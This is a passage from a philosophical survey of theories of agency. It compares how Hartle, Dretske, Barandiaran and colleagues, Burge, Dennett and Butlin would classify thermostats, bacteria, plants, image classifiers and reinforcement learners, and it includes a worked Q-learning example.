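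Like Dretske's demand for a probability of 1, this sets a standard that hardly anything could meet. Fields accepts that hypotheses about boundaries can help predict what will happen, and denies only that observation could ever confirm them. The equation also allows some boundaries to be better than others. The interaction term is small if the line runs through the space between two planets, and enormous if it runs through the middle of one. The total energy is the same in both cases, but only the first line lets an astronomer predict the motion of each part while nearly ignoring the other.

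### Whether the boundary is found or chosen

Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) argue in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* that someone always has to choose where an agent's boundary lies. They work on reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards, and start from an existing definition of an agent as something that has a boundary, is the source of its own actions, has goals, and adapts its behaviour to pursue them. They argue that none of these four properties can be settled without a prior commitment, and they call the set of commitments a reference frame.

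The physicist Niels Bohr gave the example of a person holding a stick. The stick can count as part of the person or part of the surroundings, depending on the activity. The boundary of a program that learns with a neural network can also be drawn in different places. The agent could be the whole network and its random-number generator, or only the last few layers. This choice can change things that matter to researchers, such as which behaviour is optimal.

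The other commitments work similarly. Whether a system is the source of its action depends on which variables the causal model includes. A broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20° could have that as its goal, unless we adopt a principle that rules out trivial goals. A fixed rule that gives a different output for each input is adaptive if any change of output counts as adapting, but not if adapting means changing the rule.

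Abel and colleagues call these choices arbitrary, which is a stronger claim than their examples support. A quantity can depend on a frame and still be real. A car's speed, for example, has a definite value in each frame of reference, and physics explains how to convert it from one frame to another. Abel and colleagues haven't yet defined their frames precisely or given a rule for converting between them. And although several boundaries are plausible, not all are equally good, and one that enclosed only the hiker's left hand and the far side of the Moon would not be plausible.

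They come close to this reply when they suggest choosing frames by how well they predict or explain. The suggestion comes from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who held that we should treat something as having beliefs and goals when doing so is useful. But how well a frame predicts what the hiker will do is a fact about her and doesn't depend on who is asking. If the entries in her notebook are perfect, someone who knows everything about her brain at dawn can predict which tree she will climb only half the time. Someone who also knows what is in the notebook will always be right, and knowing the pattern on her tent wouldn't help.

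Prediction still doesn't determine a single boundary. Including more of the world in the system never makes the best possible prediction worse, so we have to decide how much extra accuracy justifies a larger system. The boundary also depends on what we want to predict and over what period. The hiker's notebook matters a great deal for predicting this morning's climb but not her digestion, and over the years she will fill many notebooks while keeping the same body. Krakauer and colleagues similarly warn that their measures may not detect any individuals over very short or very long periods.

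Someone has to choose which variables to compare when measuring mutual information, but its value is then a matter of fact. Boundaries seem to work the same way, and some depend much less on choice than others. A bacterium's membrane is a good boundary for questions about its food, energy and movements, over any period from a second to its whole life. The notebook belongs with the hiker for a much narrower set of questions, which may be why people disagree about whether it is part of her.

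## Whether using information is enough to make something an agent

A thermostat has a fairly clear boundary, but people may still disagree about what kind of thing it is. Hartle counted it as an information gathering and utilizing system (IGUS), while Dretske denied that it does anything for reasons of its own.

These two claims are compatible. Hartle doesn't say that every IGUS acts for reasons, and Dretske could accept that a thermostat acquires information and responds to it. They would also predict the same room temperature, so much of any disagreement over whether the thermostat is an agent would be about what "agent" means.

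How people use the word "agent" depends partly on which agents they think of first. Philosophers usually start with competent adults and ask what else resembles them. *Why people are atypical agents* recommends starting with simple systems that pursue goals through feedback, such as insects. People would then be agents only by extension, as countries and corporations are.

But people who agreed on a definition would still disagree about whether a system's goals come from the system or its designer, and whether the system learned its responses or had them from the start.

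### Regulation, guidance and reasons

A system regulates a quantity when it keeps that quantity near a particular value by counteracting disturbances. In 1943 Arturo Rosenblueth, Norbert Wiener and Julian Bigelow proposed that this kind of feedback could explain purposeful behaviour in animals and machines. Nahas (2025), in *Organisms as Agents*, objects that a goal has to belong to an agent. A knife is for cutting only because people make it or use it to cut, and a thermostat's target temperature similarly seems to be a goal only because of the people who make or use the thermostat.

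A system uses information, in the sense discussed so far, when information guides its behaviour. This is more than regulation in some respects and less in others. A male spider that follows a female's scent to her web uses information but, unlike a regulator, he isn't keeping anything steady.

Acting for reasons takes more than using information. A forgetful hiker climbs one of two trees because she wants her food and thinks it is there. If she wanted to hide from a bear instead, the same belief about the food might lead her to climb the other one. It is hard to find a similar combination of belief and desire in a bacterium, even though it uses information to guide its swimming.

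In *The cognitive agent*, Vakarelov (2011) argues that a system becomes an agent when it uses information, but only if it already maintains itself. Vakarelov imagines a series of design problems in which a system first has to persist, then affect its surroundings in ways that help it persist, and then use information to choose better actions. Only systems that solve this last problem are autonomous agents. A cell maintains itself by making the parts that keep it going, whereas an eddy in a river persists because of the current and the shape of the river bed. By this standard the thermostat uses information but isn't an agent, because it does nothing to maintain itself.

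### Norms of the system's own

Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde (2009), in *Defining Agency*, develop this idea into three conditions. An agent has to mark itself off from its surroundings as an individual. It has to be the active source of its interaction with them, which they call asymmetry. And it has to act according to norms that it generates itself. They apply the conditions to five cases:

| Case | Individual? | Active source? | Norm of its own? | Agent? |
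|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gas in a container | No | No | No | No |
| Cell undergoing passive osmosis | Yes | No | Yes, if it benefits | No |
| Person with a Parkinson's tremor | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Kitten that its mother is warming | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Bacterium steering to support its metabolism | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The verdict on the person concerns only the tremor, since the same person is an agent when reaching for a cup.

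They argue for the first condition from the problem already raised for the view that observers impose boundaries, which is that each observer would need another to draw its own boundary. A cell avoids this problem because it continually rebuilds its own membrane and chemical machinery. More formally, they require a network of processes in which each process depends on at least one other, enables at least one other, and would run down if isolated.

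Norms come from the same fact about the cell. Unlike a planet, which can't fail to obey the law of gravity, a cell can fail to do what it must do to stay alive, and nobody outside the cell has to set this standard.

The second condition gave them more trouble. They considered saying that an agent supplies the energy for its actions, but a gliding bird lets the wind do most of the work. They also considered looking for statistical signs that the system influences its surroundings more than they influence it. But for most of the way down, someone diving off a cliff moves much like someone falling off it. They settled on the idea that an agent changes the terms of the interaction:

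dS/dt = F_Q(S, E)

dE/dt = G_Q(S, E)

Δp = H_T(S), where p is part of Q.

S is the state of the system, E is the state of its environment, and Q is the set of conditions that govern how they affect each other. System and environment play the same role in the first two equations. In the third, the system can alter some of those conditions, p, over some period T. The diver's legs change whether the ground is holding her up, and gravity then pulls her down. Barandiaran and colleagues admit that the modeller often chooses which quantities to treat as conditions and which as ordinary variables, so this asymmetry partly depends on the model, as boundaries do.

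Kolchinsky and Wolpert can agree with much of this. Their viability measure also takes persistence as the standard, and the tremor would fail their test because scrambling its correlations with the surroundings wouldn't make the person less likely to survive. Osmosis is a harder case for them. A cell might burst if the concentration inside it stopped following the concentration outside, so it seems to need this flow of information even though it isn't doing anything. Information that helps a system survive therefore isn't enough for agency, unless soaking up water counts as an action.

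But the three conditions may depend on information more than they appear to. In a candle flame, heat melts the wax, the wax feeds the flame, and the rising hot air draws in oxygen. Each process depends on another and enables another, and the rising air changes how the flame interacts with the room in a way that keeps it burning. Barandiaran and colleagues can exclude the flame by pointing out that an agent compensates for threats to itself. They say that even very simple organisms have mechanisms that detect and regulate what is happening to them. But detecting a threat requires an internal state correlated with it, so they seem to need the use of information too.

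They disagree with the information theorists about machines, arguing that a system that only optimises a function someone else has fixed isn't a model of agency. The camera that steers its own solar panel can pass the scrambling test. But its circuits stay intact when the battery runs down, and someone could recharge it a year later, whereas a cell usually decays once its metabolism stops. The contrast isn't absolute, since laboratories routinely freeze bacteria and revive them years later.

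Barandiaran and colleagues think something could be an agent without being alive. They suggest that a habit might sustain itself through the behaviour it produces, and so have norms of its own. A robot with habits like this might be an agent even without a metabolism.

### Agency without representation

The philosopher Tyler Burge sets a lower standard for organisms. In work from 2009 and 2010, quoted at length in Pollon's *Agency in the Natural World* (2019), he describes a primitive agency that consists of coordinated behaviour by a whole organism and needs no beliefs, intentions or even perceptions. When a paramecium eats, the whole animal rotates so that its gullet faces the food, and Burge counts this as something the animal does. He doesn't count the passage of proteins through its membrane, because that doesn't involve the whole animal in the same way.

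The best argument for this view is that swimming and eating look like actions in creatures of every size. If we say that a paramecium isn't doing anything because it has no beliefs, we are making human psychology the standard for all activity. Burge also wants to explain how perception developed, and it makes sense that animals moved about and fed before they could perceive. According to a review of his 2010 book *Origins of Objectivity* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, he still thinks the line between sensation and perception is a real division in nature, even though an anatomist would find a continuum from an amoeba's sensitivity to light to human vision.

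An organism that lacks representations may still use information. The paramecium can turn its gullet towards the food only if something in it varies with where the food is. A better challenge would be a paramecium that had lost all its senses and swam at random. It would still have to coordinate its cilia, the tiny hairs that drive it forward, and it would bump into food now and then. On Burge's description, its swimming seems to be an action. An information theorist could answer that the cilia have to carry information about one another, but that isn't information about the surroundings.

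Burge may be right that an organism can act, in a minimal sense, without using information about its surroundings. But a blind paramecium can't go somewhere because of what is there. People who think information matters to agency could reasonably say that this is the ability they were trying to explain.

Another objection, from Pollon, is that Burge's account is trivial because no finding could show it to be wrong. Burge says that actions come from an organism's central capacities, while shivering and sneezing are peripheral. In an animal with a brain, this roughly matches the difference between what the central nervous system controls and what it doesn't. But a paramecium has no nervous system, and Burge gives no biological test for which of its processes are central. Pollon's conclusion seems too harsh, because the contrast between rotating and absorbing protein is clear enough, but the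 complaint is fair for cases in between.

Pollon's own proposal gives information a larger role. The alga *Chlamydomonas* swims in response to light, and the tiny crustacean *Daphnia* moves up and down in the water over the course of a day. Pollon argues that each uses several kinds of sensory input to find the best overall place to be, given its often competing needs, rather than simply reacting to a single feature of its surroundings. Pollon takes this kind of movement to be the basic form of agency, which humans share.

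### Agency as successful prediction

Daniel Dennett thought it was a mistake to look for a hidden fact that makes something an agent. In his 1981 essay "True Believers", he says that a system has beliefs and desires if we can reliably predict its behaviour by assuming that it has them and acts rationally. He called this way of predicting behaviour the intentional stance. We could predict that a lectern won't move by saying that it believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants to stay there, but we can already predict this without assuming it has beliefs or desires.

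A thermostat is only a slightly better candidate, since we can predict what it will do just as easily from its wiring. But Dennett imagines gradually improving it so that it could also see people shivering, understand someone who told it the room was cold, and order fuel when supplies ran low. It would soon have so many ways of detecting and warming a cold room that the easiest way to predict its next action would be to assume that it wanted the room warm. No single improvement seems to turn the device into an agent. This is Dennett's best argument, and it counts against a sharp line between agents and mere devices.

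An information theorist can accept the gradual series and still ask why the intentional stance works on the improved thermostat and not on the lectern. The obvious explanation is that the thermostat's behaviour depends on internal states that correlate with the temperature. Dennett could agree. On this reading, the use of information explains why some things are worth treating as agents.

Prediction alone may also fail to settle what a system wants and believes. We could predict the movements of the mutant bacterium that swims away from food equally well by assuming that it wants to avoid food, or that it wants food and is always wrong about where the food is. Dennett would favour the second assumption, because he thinks we should attribute the desires that a creature ought to have given its biological needs. But that relies on a standard other than prediction, much as Kolchinsky and Wolpert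 rely on survival when they say that the mutant's information has negative value.

### Bacteria and plants

These theories disagree most about simple organisms such as bacteria. In 1969 the biochemist Julius Adler reported evidence that *E. coli* responds to what its receptors detect, not to the nourishment it gets from it. The bacteria swam towards some chemicals that they couldn't use as food, and some chemicals that they digested readily didn't attract them. Mutants that had lost the ability to digest the sugar galactose still swam towards it.

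Adler's mutants kept steering when it did nothing for the cell, which is good evidence that information guides it. Binding at the receptors normally goes with food, and when an experimenter breaks that link, the cell's steering follows the receptors. This result also makes the bacterium a less certain example for Barandiaran and colleagues, who chose steering that depends on metabolism as their example. They leave open how to classify behaviour that helps an organism but comes from a mechanism that works independently of the rest of it, and much of what *E. coli* does may be like this.

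Some non-living things can also swim up a gradient. *What is a Minimal Model of Cognition?* discusses active materials, which are non-living things that propel themselves. Some of them follow gradients, avoid obstacles, signal and move in coordinated groups. An oil droplet may follow a gradient simply because the chemical makes its surface tension uneven, which pulls it along. A bacterium compares the present with the recent past, and its motors respond to the result. Someone who watched only their paths might not notice this difference, which is a reason to look inside a system before deciding whether it uses information.

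Whether plants count as agents on Dretske's account depends largely on whether they can learn. The scarlet gilia's change of colour is not evidence that they can, because Dretske and his critics agree that the plant inherited it. In 2016 Monica Gagliano and colleagues reported that pea seedlings could learn by association. They grew the seedlings in Y-shaped mazes and for three days used a fan to signal which arm the light would come from. When they later turned on the fan alone, it influenced which arm the trained seedlings grew into, but had no such effect on untrained ones. If this result is right, peas come close to meeting Dretske's conditions.

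Kasey Markel repeated the experiment in 2020 with more plants, and analysed the results without knowing which training each plant had received. The fan had no detectable effect. Resting a theory of agency on the first result would be unwise, but the two studies show that experiments can answer Dretske's question about plants. Burge's view is harder to test this way, because he denies that plants behave at all. Pollon notes that biologists commonly use the word "behave" more broadly.

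### Programs that learn from rewards

The image classifier in Butlin's objection to Dretske learns from pictures and from corrections to its labels. It develops internal states that correlate with, say, pandas, and these states come to cause the output "panda" because of that correlation. This is all that Dretske requires, but the program doesn't seem to be trying to achieve anything by giving the label.

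Butlin compares it with reinforcement learning, in which nobody tells the program the right answer. The program acts, receives a reward that may be zero, and finds itself in a new situation that depends partly on what it did. To do well, it has to learn that some actions are worth taking because of what they make possible later. One common method, Q-learning, keeps an estimate Q(s, a) of the total reward to expect after taking action a in situation s. After each action, it moves the estimate in the direction of

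R + γQ(s′, a′) − Q(s, a),

where R is the immediate reward, s′ is the new situation, a′ is the action there with the highest estimate, and γ is a number that discounts later rewards.

Suppose a program can open a door, which earns nothing, and then eat a meal worth 10. It could instead take a snack worth 1, which ends the episode. With γ at 0.9, and each estimate moving halfway towards its new target, repeatedly opening the door and eating gives these values:

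| Meals so far | Estimate for opening the door | Estimate for eating the meal |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 5 |
| 2 | 2.25 | 7.5 |
| 3 | 4.5 | 8.75 |
| Very many | 9 | 10 |

After two meals, the program's estimate for opening the door is already higher than its estimate for the snack could ever be. The program now opens the door because of what that leads to.

Butlin therefore keeps Dretske's requirement that a system learn to respond selectively to what it registers, and adds a second. The learning process must be sensitive to how outputs affect later inputs and must serve to increase some kind of feedback over a whole series of interactions. The image classifier fails the second requirement because its label for one picture has no effect on which picture comes next.

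Like Dretske, Butlin makes agency depend on history. Someone could record everything a reinforcement learner does and train a second program, by correction alone, to copy it. The copy would make the same moves, but Butlin denies that it would be an agent, because its training never took account of their consequences. Dennett's stance would work equally well on both programs. Butlin also thinks a program remains an agent after its training stops, because its earlier learning still explains what it does.

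The added requirement may exclude more than Butlin intends. He says that a program generally isn't an agent if it only learns which of several options brings the most reward and its choices don't change the situation it faces next. Dretske's bird learns something similar when it learns to avoid monarchs, since refusing one butterfly may have little effect on which one it meets next. A real bird would still be an agent because it also learns where to fly and when to hide, but learning to avoid monarchs, Dretske's central example, might not be enough to show this.

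Hartle's robot predicts which card will come next, but in his description nothing it does changes the cards. *Agency as a functional kind* (2026) proposes that an agent's essential ability is to model what would happen if it acted in different ways. The robot would qualify only if its schema included the effects of its own actions. Hartle's third condition allows this but doesn't require it.

Some learning programs do have such models. *Reinforcement learning and artificial agency* (Butlin 2023) argues that artificial reinforcement learners meet plausible conditions for minimal agency. Butlin thinks we may reasonably say that those that use a model of their surroundings to search ahead through possible actions can act for reasons. This is a much stronger conclusion than Dretske reached about machines, though it builds on his theory.

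Philosophers have since turned to language agents, systems that use a language model to decide what to do. According to course slides from Sorbonne Université, Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini argued in 2025 that the leading theories of mind together imply that such systems plausibly have beliefs and desires. According to the same slides, Butlin accepted in 2024 that many of them are genuine agents. Barandiaran and colleagues' conditions suggest that a system is not an agent if its goals come entirely from its users and designers, however well it reasons.

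### How the verdicts compare

The table applies each account to the main examples. Some of the entries follow from an account's stated conditions and not from anything its author wrote about the case:

| | Hartle: an IGUS? | Dretske: acts for its own reasons? | Barandiaran and colleagues: an agent? | Burge: a primitive agent? | Butlin: an agent? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | Yes | No | No | Concerns organisms only | No |
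| Plant that can't learn | Yes | No | Yes, if it regulates its exchanges | No | No |
| Bacterium | Yes | No | Yes, if its steering serves its metabolism | Probably | No, unless evolution can replace learning |
| Image classifier | Unclear | Yes, by his conditions | No | Concerns organisms only | No |
| Reinforcement learner | Probably | Yes, by his conditions | No, if its goal comes from outside | Concerns organisms only | Yes |

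It is uncertain whether a bacterium counts as an agent on Butlin's account, because he defines agency in terms of learning but also says that a goal requires a history of "learning or selection of a particular kind". A bacterium's swimming affects what it senses next, and natural selection favoured this swimming because of where it takes the bacterium.

These accounts differ partly over whether an agent must be able to correct its own mistakes. Suppose someone reversed each system's responses. A thermostat would go on heating a hot room until somebody repaired it. A bacterium would swim away from food for the rest of its life, though a mutation might restore the response in one of its descendants. A bird or a program that was still learning could correct the fault itself, so it would meet the requirement. Like the thermostat and the bacterium, a program that had finished training would not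 correct the fault, but Butlin still counts it as an agent because of how it came to act as it does.
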